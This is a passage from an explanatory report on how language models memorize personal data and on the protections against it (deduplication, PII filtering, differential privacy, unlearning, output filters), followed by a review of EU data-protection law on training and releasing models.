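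Together, the two studies suggest that chats pose less privacy risk when a developer trains only on the replies. When a developer trains on an email archive as ordinary text, the model is trained to predict every name and number in it. The risk from simulated workplaces may fall between the two, because an agent reads the emails but is rewarded for what it does with them. Neither study tested that kind of training.

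### Can synthetic copies protect the originals?

A developer with sensitive records could have one model rewrite them and then train another model only on the rewritten versions. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, published in October 2026, tests this with fictional medical records. The researchers started with 5,000 records and added 100 more, each for a patient taking a made-up drug such as "Mabsartinib". Each added record appeared 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times. After two epochs of fine-tuning, they measured how strongly each model predicted the made-up drug when given the start of the record or when asked what the patient had been prescribed.

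The result depended on the rewriting instructions. One prompt called for a paraphrase that preserved every medical fact. In the published example, this paraphrase kept the patient's name, date of birth, address and drug. The other prompt instructed the rewriting model to replace any rare detail that could identify the patient with a plausible fictional one. This version changed the name, birth date and address, and replaced Mabsartinib with a real drug. Models trained on records rewritten the second way revealed much less. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, the protection held even for records that appeared 64 times. More capable rewriting models generally protected the secrets better, probably because they are better at identifying unusual details.

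Training once on five separate rewrites of each record gave no advantage over training five times on a single rewrite.

Most sellers of workplace records promise to remove PII, but removing it alone worked poorly. Models trained on records without names and addresses learned the planted drugs about as well as models trained on the originals. They could not necessarily connect a drug to a patient, because the filter had replaced the names it detected with placeholders. The test question also included the drug's first letter. But someone who already knows an unusual fact about a person can recognize them by it, so a model that repeats the rest of the record could still expose that person to a colleague or relative.

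The made-up drugs probably make rewriting look safer than it would be with real records, because their strange names are easy to spot. A real patient may be identifiable from a combination of ordinary facts, such as a small town, an occupation and the year of an operation. The scores also don't rule out other traces. The paper cites work by Meeus and colleagues on detecting, from generated text alone, whether a particular record was in the original data.

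Replacing rare details can also make the data less accurate. In the published example, the rewriting model gave a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay a prescription for imatinib, a cancer drug. A developer who wants a model to learn about rare diseases needs some of the unusual facts this method removes.

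## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

Besides rewriting records to keep personal details out of a model, developers can remove text before training, limit what the model learns from each record, edit the finished model, or check its output. *Hubble* also supports diluting sensitive text and placing it early in training, but both methods leave the text in the corpus.

### Deduplication

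Deduplication removes repeated text from a corpus. Simple versions drop identical pages or paragraphs but miss passages that recur inside otherwise different text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, although C4's creators had already removed duplicate paragraphs.

Lee and colleagues built two tools. The first finds passages of at least 50 tokens that repeat exactly and deletes the extra copies. It joins the corpus into one string and sorts every position alphabetically by the text that follows, which puts copies of a passage next to each other. One pass through the sorted list then finds all the repeats.

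The second tool finds pages that are nearly the same, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the names of the airports. It breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and compares the two sets:

similarity = number of sequences on both pages ÷ number of sequences on either page

Comparing every pair of pages directly would take too long, so the tool first compares short numerical fingerprints, a method called MinHash, and then checks the likely matches more carefully. With the researchers' settings, the chance that the fingerprints flag a pair with similarity *s* is:

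1 − (1 − *s*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that deduplication flags two pages as near-duplicates is 99% if their similarity is 0.8, 30% if it is 0.7 and less than 2% if it is 0.6. Two pages that give the same home address in mostly different words will therefore almost certainly both stay in the corpus.

To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4 and one on each tool's output. They generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt. The table shows the share of output tokens in runs of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

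| Training data | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-identical pages removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication, or removing repeated text from the training data, cut copying by a factor of 6 to 14. It also made Lee and colleagues' datasets up to 19% smaller, which saves computing power, and the models predicted new text about as well as before. The researchers warn that removing repeats could strip the attribution from a quotation or hurt tasks that depend on memorized facts, though they did not test for these effects.

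Removing duplicates reduces copying so sharply because copying rises much faster than the number of duplicates. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that when a passage appears ten times in the training data, models generate it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appears once. If output grows with the cube of the number of copies, as those figures suggest, removing half the copies of a passage would make models generate it one-eighth as often.

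Kandpal and colleagues also report that a model trained on deduplicated text emitted about 20 times less training data. This is weak independent confirmation, because they tested two of Lee and colleagues' own models and simply counted longer copies. They also found that membership inference did little better than chance on text that appeared once. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, their best attack still caught 10% of the single-copy passages that the model had generated, so a few remained quite exposed.

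Carlini and colleagues tested the same family of models and argue that deduplication is bound to be imperfect on very large corpora, partly because "duplicate" has several reasonable definitions. Near-copies are a particular problem. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted artificial 100-token passages in books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on those books. Each passage appeared ten times, and in most versions the researchers changed some tokens in nine of the ten copies.

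| Version of the passage in the training data | AUC of membership inference |
|---|---|
| 1 copy | 0.59 |
| 10 copies, 32 tokens changed in each near-copy | 0.68 |
| 10 copies, 4 tokens changed in each near-copy | 0.87 |
| 10 exact copies | 0.90 |

Changing four tokens hardly reduced memorization, but if the changes are evenly spaced, no two copies share a run of 50 tokens, so the exact-match tool deletes nothing. Such near-copies also occur without anyone planning them, and Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of repeated passages in the Pile also had at least one near-copy with four or fewer changed tokens.

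Short personal details are even harder to catch. Suppose a sole trader's name and mobile number appear in forty online directories. The name and number take up perhaps 15 tokens, far below the 50-token threshold, and the rest of each page is different. Lowering the threshold to 15 would also delete many ordinary phrases. Deduplication therefore works best on leaked messages that many sites have copied in full, and does little about personal details that recur in different text.

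### Filtering out personal details

Filters search for personal details in the training text and delete or replace them. The audits of web corpora showed that filters are much better at finding email addresses than phone numbers or sensitive facts in ordinary sentences. Filtering can also change the risk to people whose details remain.

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text containing email addresses from the Enron collection, each planted once. They gave the model 25,000 prompts, cleared the training data of every address the model produced, and fine-tuned the original model again on what remained. Given the same prompts, the new model produced addresses that the first had not. They had to repeat the process four times before no new addresses appeared.

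Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether this was normal variation between training runs, Borkar and colleagues retrained five models on the unchanged data. These revealed fewer distinct addresses than the models trained after a deletion. The newly exposed addresses had already been unusually easy for the first model to predict, so they were probably close to being exposed from the start.

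Filtering out most addresses should still make the remaining ones safer on average, even if a few people end up worse off. In another experiment, the researchers added addresses instead. When the dataset contained ten times as many, the model produced the original addresses more than seven times as often under random sampling. Nobody can identify in advance the people whom filtering will leave worse off, so a developer who deletes someone's details on request needs to test again whether the new model reveals anyone else's.

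Borkar and colleagues also found 177 email addresses that a model did not reveal soon after seeing them but did reveal after training on other text. That later text often contained the same names as the addresses. When the researchers removed the overlapping text and retrained the model, it revealed only 10 of the 177. A filter that deletes email addresses but keeps names could therefore leave text that helps expose any address it misses. These experiments used small fine-tuning datasets and only one kind of personal detail, and no one has repeated them for pretraining.

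### Why might protection cost accuracy?

Deduplication does little harm to a model's performance because the model learns almost nothing from the hundredth copy of a passage. But a passage that appears only once may contain something the model can't learn elsewhere. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model may need to memorize such examples to be as accurate as possible.

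Suppose a program is trained to name the animal in a photo, and only one of its 50,000 training photos shows a certain odd-looking kind of bird. That kind might appear in one of every 50,000 photos, so the program will probably be shown it again, or in one of every 50 million, so it almost certainly won't. A single photo isn't enough to tell which. Memorizing that this animal is a bird helps in the first case and does no harm in the second, so the most accurate program memorizes every such example, including many that will never be useful.

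Feldman defines the memorization of an example as the difference that including it makes:

memorization = Pr(correct label, if trained with the example) − Pr(correct label, if trained without it)

He also estimates the cost of avoiding it. In his numerical case, 50,000 examples come from 50,000 possible groups, and the *i*-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. Each of these that the program gets wrong adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error rate. A program that guesses among ten labels will be wrong nine times in ten, so the extra error is about:

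0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07

This adds seven percentage points to an error rate that could have been about 15%.

The argument assumes that rare groups together make up a large share of the data, that a program can't work out the label of a rare example from the other groups, and that learning one example helps with others from the same group. Even if all this holds, the argument only shows that the program has to remember the label, not the photo.

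In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) study some artificial tasks, including a simplified version of predicting the next symbol in a text. They prove that any learner with nearly the best possible accuracy on these tasks must store almost everything about many of its training examples, including details that have nothing to do with the task.

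In one task, the learner has to recognize groups of binary strings. Each group fixes the digits in some positions and leaves the others random. Suppose strings in one group always have a 1 in positions 1 and 4. A learner that has seen only 101101 can't tell which positions matter, so it has to keep all six digits. If it then sees 110100, it can forget the digits in positions 2, 3 and 6, because the two strings agree only in positions 1, 4 and 5. Each new example rules out about half of the remaining irrelevant positions.

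For *n* examples of *d* bits each, the learner must store an amount of irrelevant information proportional to *n* × *d*. The proof assumes that the groups are independent of one another, which the researchers call a significant simplification for natural language. It also does not establish that an attacker could extract the stored information, although the researchers did extract it from some simple classifiers. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) likewise concludes that memorization is necessary in certain tasks with only one relevant example. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

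Neither theory implies that a language model has to memorize phone numbers. The learner in these proofs keeps irrelevant details because it cannot recognize them, but a developer often can. A private person's phone number helps predict almost nothing except itself, so deleting it before training should reduce accuracy very little. The conflict between privacy and accuracy is much harder to avoid when a fact is both personal and useful, such as how one patient with a very rare disease responded to a drug.

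### How does differential privacy work?

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the resulting model. Because training involves random choices, the same data can produce many different models. A training method *M* has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results:

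Pr(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*) + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely including a record can make any result. The limit is a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, at ε = 2, about 3,000 at ε = 8, and nearly 9 million at ε = 16, so even a small increase in ε weakens the guarantee substantially. The parameter δ (delta) allows for rare failures of this limit and should be tiny.

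Suppose a model trained without Jane Doe's page would output her ten-digit phone number by luck once in 10 billion attempts. If the developer adds the page and trains with ε = 2, the chance can rise to at most about 7.4 in 10 billion, plus δ. The definition also limits membership inference. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the page was in the training data can become at most 88% sure, ignoring δ. These limits apply to every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, even if the attacker has the model's parameters.

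The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is called DP-SGD. Each step works as follows:

1. The program picks a batch of records at random, giving every record the same small chance of selection.
2. For each record separately, it calculates the gradient, a list of the changes to the parameters that would make the model better at predicting that record.
3. It clips each gradient *g* by multiplying it by min(1, *C* ÷ length of *g*), so that no record's gradient is longer than a fixed limit *C*.
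4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ × *C* to the total for each parameter, divides by the batch size and updates the model.

Clipping limits how much one record can change the model, and the noise hides most of that change. If 10,000 records in a batch share a grammatical pattern, their effects add up and stand out from the noise, but the effect of a phone number in one record does not. The amount of noise doesn't grow with the batch, so private training works best with very large batches. The developer chooses σ and calculates ε and δ from the noise, each record's chance of selection and the number of steps.

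### What did Google's private model achieve?

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters. At its release, it was the largest open-weight language model trained entirely with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google trained it on the same 13-trillion-token corpus as the largest Gemma 2 model.

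Training took 100,000 steps, with σ = 0.614 and batches of about 518,000 sequences:

100,000 × 518,000 × 1,024 ≈ 53 trillion tokens

Training made about four passes over the corpus and took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations by the 6*ND* formula. That is enough to train an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters at the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. Developers also train ordinary small models on more tokens than recommended, so privacy does not account for all of the extra computation, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much larger a model Google could otherwise have trained.

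VaultGemma was also much less accurate than Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. Scores in the table are percentages. GPT-2 refers to the 1.5-billion-parameter version from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
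| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so differential privacy explains only part of the difference. The largest relative loss is on TriviaQA, which tests how well a model recalls facts. This fits Feldman's argument, because private training most strongly suppresses rarely mentioned facts.

Private models also replace missing facts with false ones. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked their claims against the real articles. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though OpenAI trained it before the articles existed. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma, scored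 50.3%.

In one study, privacy noise spread a model's predictions over more possible next words, which made wrong answers more likely. A model protected this way is therefore less likely to reveal a true fact about a person, but it may be more likely to invent a false one.

Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on made-up facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, to see how often a fact must appear for a model trained with differential privacy to learn it. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each of 15 epochs. At ε = 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts even at that rate. These thresholds can't apply to large-scale training, since VaultGemma answered some trivia questions correctly at ε = 2. The experiment used a tiny dataset, where noise does much more damage than in batches of half a million sequences.

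### Can people still extract text from VaultGemma?

Sinha and colleagues ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million passages from VaultGemma's training data, counting near matches as well as exact ones. They detected no memorization, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had memorized some text.

A random sample contains few passages that recur often. For a harder test, Diwan, Wang and Alabi's 2026 workshop paper, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, used 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile and have only one possible continuation there. The table shows how many the models completed on the first attempt.

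| Model | Exact | Within 10% of the original |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 13.6% | 21.2% |

In the paper's abstract, VaultGemma's second figure is 12.6%. VaultGemma reproduced only about 30% less of this repeated text than the ordinary model of the same size. With five attempts per passage, its rate of exact reproduction rose to 9.8%.

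Diwan and colleagues could not check VaultGemma's training corpus, so they don't know how many of the test passages it contained. They also had no model that had certainly never seen the passages, so they couldn't measure how many a model could guess. But guessing can't easily explain one case, in which VaultGemma was given half of a hash, a string of random-looking characters, and correctly produced the other half.

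They also gave VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of Mark is", and two of the answers matched real people's details on the web. These matches are much weaker evidence, because the prompts used common first names, and a model that invents plausible details for someone called Mark will sometimes match a real person's.

### Why doesn't the guarantee cover repeated facts?

The results of Diwan and colleagues don't contradict VaultGemma's guarantee, which protects one sequence at a time. If Jane Doe's phone number appears in *k* sequences, removing her from the corpus means removing all *k*, and each removal can change the probabilities by another factor of *e*^ε. If *p* is the chance that a model trained on none of the *k* sequences would output the number, applying the definition *k* times gives:

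highest chance allowed = *e*^(*k*ε) × *p* + δ × (*e*^(*k*ε) − 1) ÷ (*e*^ε − 1)

The table uses VaultGemma's parameters and a one-in-10-billion chance of guessing the number.

| Sequences containing the number | Highest chance per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 160 million |
| 7 | 1 in 7,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 18 |
| 12 | No limit |

With twelve sequences, the formula no longer rules out even a model that recites the number every time. The formula gives only upper limits, and a real model would probably stay far below most of them. A more careful calculation for groups of sequences might also reduce these limits. But people whose details appear on dozens of pages, who are the most exposed to accurate recall, get essentially no formal protection.

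Google included some documents up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data to give better sources more weight, although it included documents from most sources fewer than three times. The privacy guarantee treats each copy as a separate record, so even a page that appears only once on the web may count as several sequences.

A guarantee for each person would solve this problem, but to provide it, the developer would have to know which sequences are about whom. For chat logs, the developer could group records by account, but this would protect only the user and not, for example, a sister whose illness the user describes. Web pages aren't labeled by person, and finding every page about each person would itself be a large privacy intrusion.

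### Private fine-tuning leaves pretraining text exposed

To avoid the serious drawbacks of private pretraining, developers can pretrain a model in the ordinary way and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning on sensitive records. This can look very successful. In image recognition, a model trained privately on only the standard ImageNet dataset reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8. Another model, pretrained on 4 billion web images without privacy protection and then fine-tuned privately, reached 86.8% at the stricter setting of ε = 1.

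In *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object to calling a model private when differential privacy was applied only after pretraining. They note that the pretraining text gets "absolutely no privacy", although much of it is sensitive and some people never meant to publish it. If the model recites someone's home address from that text, the developer can only reply that the address was not in the data it chose to protect.

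Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the method works as well as its test scores suggest. In one popular test, a model is pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of things like cats and airplanes. ImageNet already includes every CIFAR-10 category, whereas hospital records may have much less in common with the public web. They suggest pretraining on curated text or on text whose owners have agreed to its use, but it is unclear whether there is enough of either.

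Differential privacy can remove much of the benefit of fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on recent Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims about those AI topics were correct, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%. With differential privacy, accuracy was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at the stricter setting of ε = 8, which was no better than before fine-tuning.

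Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, also found that differential privacy gave up most of the benefit of fine-tuning, and they propose a cheaper method. They split the records at random into two halves and train a reference model on one. They then train the main model on the other half, with a penalty for each token:

penalty = *w* × max(0, log *p*main − log *p*reference − threshold)

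Each probability is the one a model gives to the correct token, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. If both halves show how doctors describe a disease, both models learn it and there is no penalty. If only the main model has seen a particular patient's phone number, its probability for the number rises well above the reference model's, and the penalty discourages it from learning the number any further. The developer doesn't have to label the sensitive text.

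In tests on student essays and medical cases, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, the method brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance. But the main model trains on only half the records, and the developer must also train the reference model. The method offers no formal guarantee, and it has the same weakness as VaultGemma. If someone's number appears in both halves, both models learn it and the penalty has no effect.

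Stopping training early is simpler still. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorization kept rising long after a model stopped getting better at predicting new text, so ending training when that improvement stops avoids much of the memorization. This helped least with rare, hard-to-predict details in otherwise ordinary text, a category that includes most phone numbers.

### Can a developer remove text after training?

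The only certain way to remove a record's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for every deletion request. Unlearning methods are meant to achieve a similar result by adjusting the finished model.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues tested three methods for removing text from a trained model, using the 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* model trained on 500 billion tokens. They took book passages and biographies that had each appeared 256 times in training, chose half to remove, and used the rest to check for damage. A successful method would make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the removed half and leave everything else unchanged.

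All three methods weakened the model's memory of the chosen text, but even with the best settings the researchers could find, each also damaged its memory of the other half and its performance on similar text it had never trained on. If a developer used such a method to remove one person's biography, the model could lose or garble facts about other people with similar biographies.

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) report more favorable results in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*. They compared 17 methods, mostly on very small models in which they had planted unwanted sequences. Their own best method, BalancedSubnet, finds the parameters that matter for the unwanted text but not for other text, and sets them to zero. In one small language model, it removed all the planted noise while perplexity rose only from 56.9 to 57.2. For a second type of planted text, in which a trigger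 word always led to the same output, it also removed everything, but perplexity rose from 63.2 to 71.9.

Sakarvadia and colleagues mainly check whether a model still performs well in general, which it can do even after losing facts about a few hundred people. *Hubble* instead checks the model on the text most similar to what was removed, which is more relevant when one person among many asks for deletion. Its test is also hard, because the text to be removed appears 256 times in 500 billion tokens, and few private details are repeated that often.

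Unlearning also requires the developer to know which text to remove, so it can't help people whose details nobody has noticed. It doesn't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and comparing an old copy with the new version might help them work out what the developer removed.

### Output filters

An output filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it and blocks text that matches the training data or looks like personal data. It doesn't require retraining the model, and a developer can add a name or number to the block list within minutes of a complaint.

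Filters that look for exact matches miss the near-copies that models often produce, and the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) warns that verbatim matches are not the only memorization risk. A filter that requires a 50-token match will let an address through because an address is shorter than that. Blocking every address would fix this but would also block the opening page of a restaurant guide, and neither filter would catch a paraphrased diagnosis.

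A filter is also a separate program that runs on the developer's servers, so it gives no protection when people run an open-weight model themselves.

### How do the protections compare?

| Protection | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Main cost | Does it still work once the parameters are public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Long passages copied across many pages | Short or reworded details that recur in different text | Very little | Yes |
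| PII filtering | Details with a recognizable format, such as email addresses | Facts in ordinary sentences, and any details the filter misses | Loss of some harmless text | Yes |
| Differential privacy in pretraining | Any single training sequence | Facts repeated across many sequences | Large losses in accuracy and computing power | Yes |
| Differential privacy in fine-tuning only | Any single fine-tuning record | All pretraining text | Much of the benefit of fine-tuning | Yes, for fine-tuning records |
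| Penalty based on a reference model | Details found in only one half of the fine-tuning data | Details found in both halves, and all pretraining text | Half the training records and some extra computing | Yes, without a formal guarantee |
| Unlearning | Text that the developer has identified | Everything else | Damage to similar text | Only in copies released afterwards |
| Output filters | Exact matches and listed details | Near-copies and paraphrases | Some wrongly blocked answers | No |

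Some of these protections work better together. If a developer cut the number of sequences containing Jane Doe's phone number from ten to two and then trained with VaultGemma's settings, the highest chance the guarantee allows would fall from 1 in 18 to 1 in 160 million. Ordinary deduplication would probably miss those repeats because the surrounding text differs. But a developer could search the corpus for phone numbers and email addresses, count how often each occurs, and delete the most repeated ones that belong to private individuals. Counting takes little compute, although someone would still have to tell a sole trader's mobile number from a company switchboard's. This would not work for a diagnosis or a divorce, which can be worded differently on every page.

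## What must a developer settle before releasing a model?

To decide whether it may release a model, a developer that has applied these protections must still determine whether it collected the training text lawfully, whether the finished model contains personal data, and what it will do when someone asks for a correction or deletion. European law covers these questions in the most detail. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people even if it is already public.

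National regulators in Europe had no common position on how the GDPR applies to AI models, so in September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, for one. The EDPB replied that December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts.

### Was it lawful to collect the text?

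Anyone who collects personal data in the EU needs a legal basis. Consent is one, but a developer can't ask everyone mentioned on billions of web pages, so companies usually rely on "legitimate interest". This has three conditions:

1. The developer has an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB gives building a chatbot as an example.
2. It needs the personal data for that purpose and has no less intrusive way to achieve it.
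3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

A shortage of text could affect the second condition, because a developer who has used up other sources can more easily argue that it needs the rest of the web. That argument fails if filtered or synthetic text would work as well.

For the third condition, regulators consider what people could reasonably expect. They look at whether the information was public, what privacy settings the website offered, and whether people know that the information is online. Peter W's phone number, which he posted for users of his software, is therefore an easier case than a chat log that someone leaked to harass the people in it.

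Developers need a further exception to use data about health, religion and other sensitive subjects. One such exception covers facts that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves, but the EDPB stresses that being publicly accessible isn't enough for a fact to qualify. If a neighbour's blog mentions a woman's cancer, she has not made it public. This may be the hardest rule for developers to follow, because they can't find every such sentence in a web corpus.

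In July 2026 the EDPB published draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Under the draft, developers would not have to notify each person individually if that were impossible or took disproportionate effort, but they should consider synthetic data first and avoid websites that clearly oppose scraping. Site owners can signal their opposition with a robots.txt file or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). The consultation closed on October 30, so the text may still change. If this advice stays in the final version, developers who ignore robots.txt will find it harder to defend their corpus as lawful. The draft also recommends filters based on text patterns, which would miss the neighbour's remark about cancer.

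In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer organisation's urgent request to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted Meta's legitimate interest, partly because users could object and Meta had taken steps to remove direct identifiers. The ruling helps developers less with scraped web pages, since the people described there usually receive no notice and may have no account through which to object.

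### Will the EU change these rules?

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One article would allow AI training on the basis of legitimate interest. The member states opposed that article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but they had accepted a version of it by October 21, when the Council, which represents them, agreed its position on the amendments.

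Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who would keep the right to object. On this reading, the article mostly confirms what developers already do. The privacy organisation noyb reads the article as presuming that the company's interest prevails (*AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies*, 2026). If noyb is right, someone who objects to training on a decades-old post would start from a much weaker position.

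The Council would also allow sensitive data in a training set if the developer had picked it up incidentally. A developer who found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A company that hosts its own model could try to do this with a filter. But if it had published parameters that held recoverable health information, everyone who had downloaded them would already have that information.

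The Council kept the existing definition of personal data (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) but added a rule for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. According to Cornelißen, such data would not be personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it, but would become personal again if the recipient passed it to someone who can. A developer might therefore buy a European company's emails, cleaned like Spirit's archive, and treat them as outside the GDPR. If it then published a model that repeated a distinctive message, a former colleague might recognise the writer.

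None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"; Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, before negotiations with the Council. A developer who releases a model now has to follow the existing GDPR.

### Does the finished model contain personal data?

If a model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not restrict copying or publishing its parameters, and nobody can demand that the developer erase anything from them. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models contain no personal data, because they store fragments of words and the mathematical relationships between them rather than information about individuals. Under this reading, people could exercise their rights over a chatbot's output but not over the model behind it.

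Five months later the EDPB declined to treat all models this way. It reasoned that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even if only software can read it. Under its test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these risks are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model
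- a user obtains it through prompts, whether or not they meant to

Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, along with their cost, the time they take, and the information that person may already have.

The test applies to every person, so a low average rate of memorization is not enough. A model that protects almost everyone's privacy could still fail by outputting one sole trader's mobile number.

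Whether a model counts as anonymous also depends on how the developer releases it. The EDPB expects regulators to demand less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one, which unknown people may attack in unknown ways. Regulators should also consider direct access to the model, where output filters don't help. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation follow a similar principle. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) explains that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is likely to use. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, the possible recipients include people who know a lot about someone in the training data.

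The EDPB says that a model cannot be anonymous if its developer designed it to answer questions about specific people using personal data from its training. It doesn't say whether this includes general chatbots, but users routinely ask them about politicians and celebrities, so many chatbots may not be anonymous.

### Is a model like a database?

The International Center for Law and Economics, an American think tank, takes a position close to Hamburg's in *LLMs Are Not Databases* (2026). It argues that parameters encode probabilities rather than records that someone can look up, so the law should focus on a model's outputs. It also warns that treating every invented statement about a person as a leak would discourage useful systems. Distinguishing invented statements from leaks is reasonable, since a false claim about someone isn't evidence that the model memorized anything about them.

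ICLE's case that memorization is rare has some weaknesses. ICLE gets a rate of 0.1% by dividing the 604 copies confirmed in the GPT-2 study by all 600,000 generated samples. But the researchers checked only 1,800 samples, and the rest may contain more copies. ICLE also says that models most easily reproduce predictable strings, and it counts phone numbers among them. In *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief, King and Saade (2026) say almost the opposite, that models may be more likely to memorize uncommon data. How often a string appears in the training data and how much of it the prompt reveals explain the evidence better than either claim.

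A model isn't a database, but that doesn't settle whether it is legally anonymous. Compressing a list of patients into a zip file makes the names unreadable without making the data anonymous. This comparison fits fairly well for text that appeared hundreds of times in the training data and that the model can reproduce, but poorly for text that appeared once, which usually nobody can recover.

In November 2025 a Munich regional court held that a language model can contain copies of its training text. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court found that the model's parameters contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, that this was a copy, and that the copyright exception for text and data mining did not cover it. This first-instance ruling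 was open to appeal. A week earlier England's High Court had ruled against Getty Images on a related point, holding that an image model is not an "infringing copy" of its training pictures if it does not store them.

The Munich ruling undermines the argument that parameters can never contain training text, but it does not establish that they contain personal data. Copyright protects original expression, whereas data protection law covers information about people, true or false, in any wording.

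| What a model can output | Likely to infringe copyright? | Personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| The full lyrics of a recent song | Yes | Usually not |
| Jane Doe's phone number | No | Yes |
| A reworded account of her illness | Usually not | Yes |
| A false claim that she committed a crime | No | Yes, though inaccurate |

A model could pass a test for copied passages, which would satisfy many copyright holders, and still reveal a named person's illness.

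### What happens if the training was unlawful?

Regulators can fine the developer, restrict its use of the data or, if proportionate, order it to erase the dataset or even the model. The EDPB's opinion distinguishes three situations.

| Who uses the model? | Does it contain personal data? | Effect of unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| The developer that trained it | Yes | Regulators decide case by case whether later use is also unlawful |
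| Another company | Yes | Regulators ask whether that company properly checked how the model was trained |
| Anyone | No | Later use of the model should not be affected |

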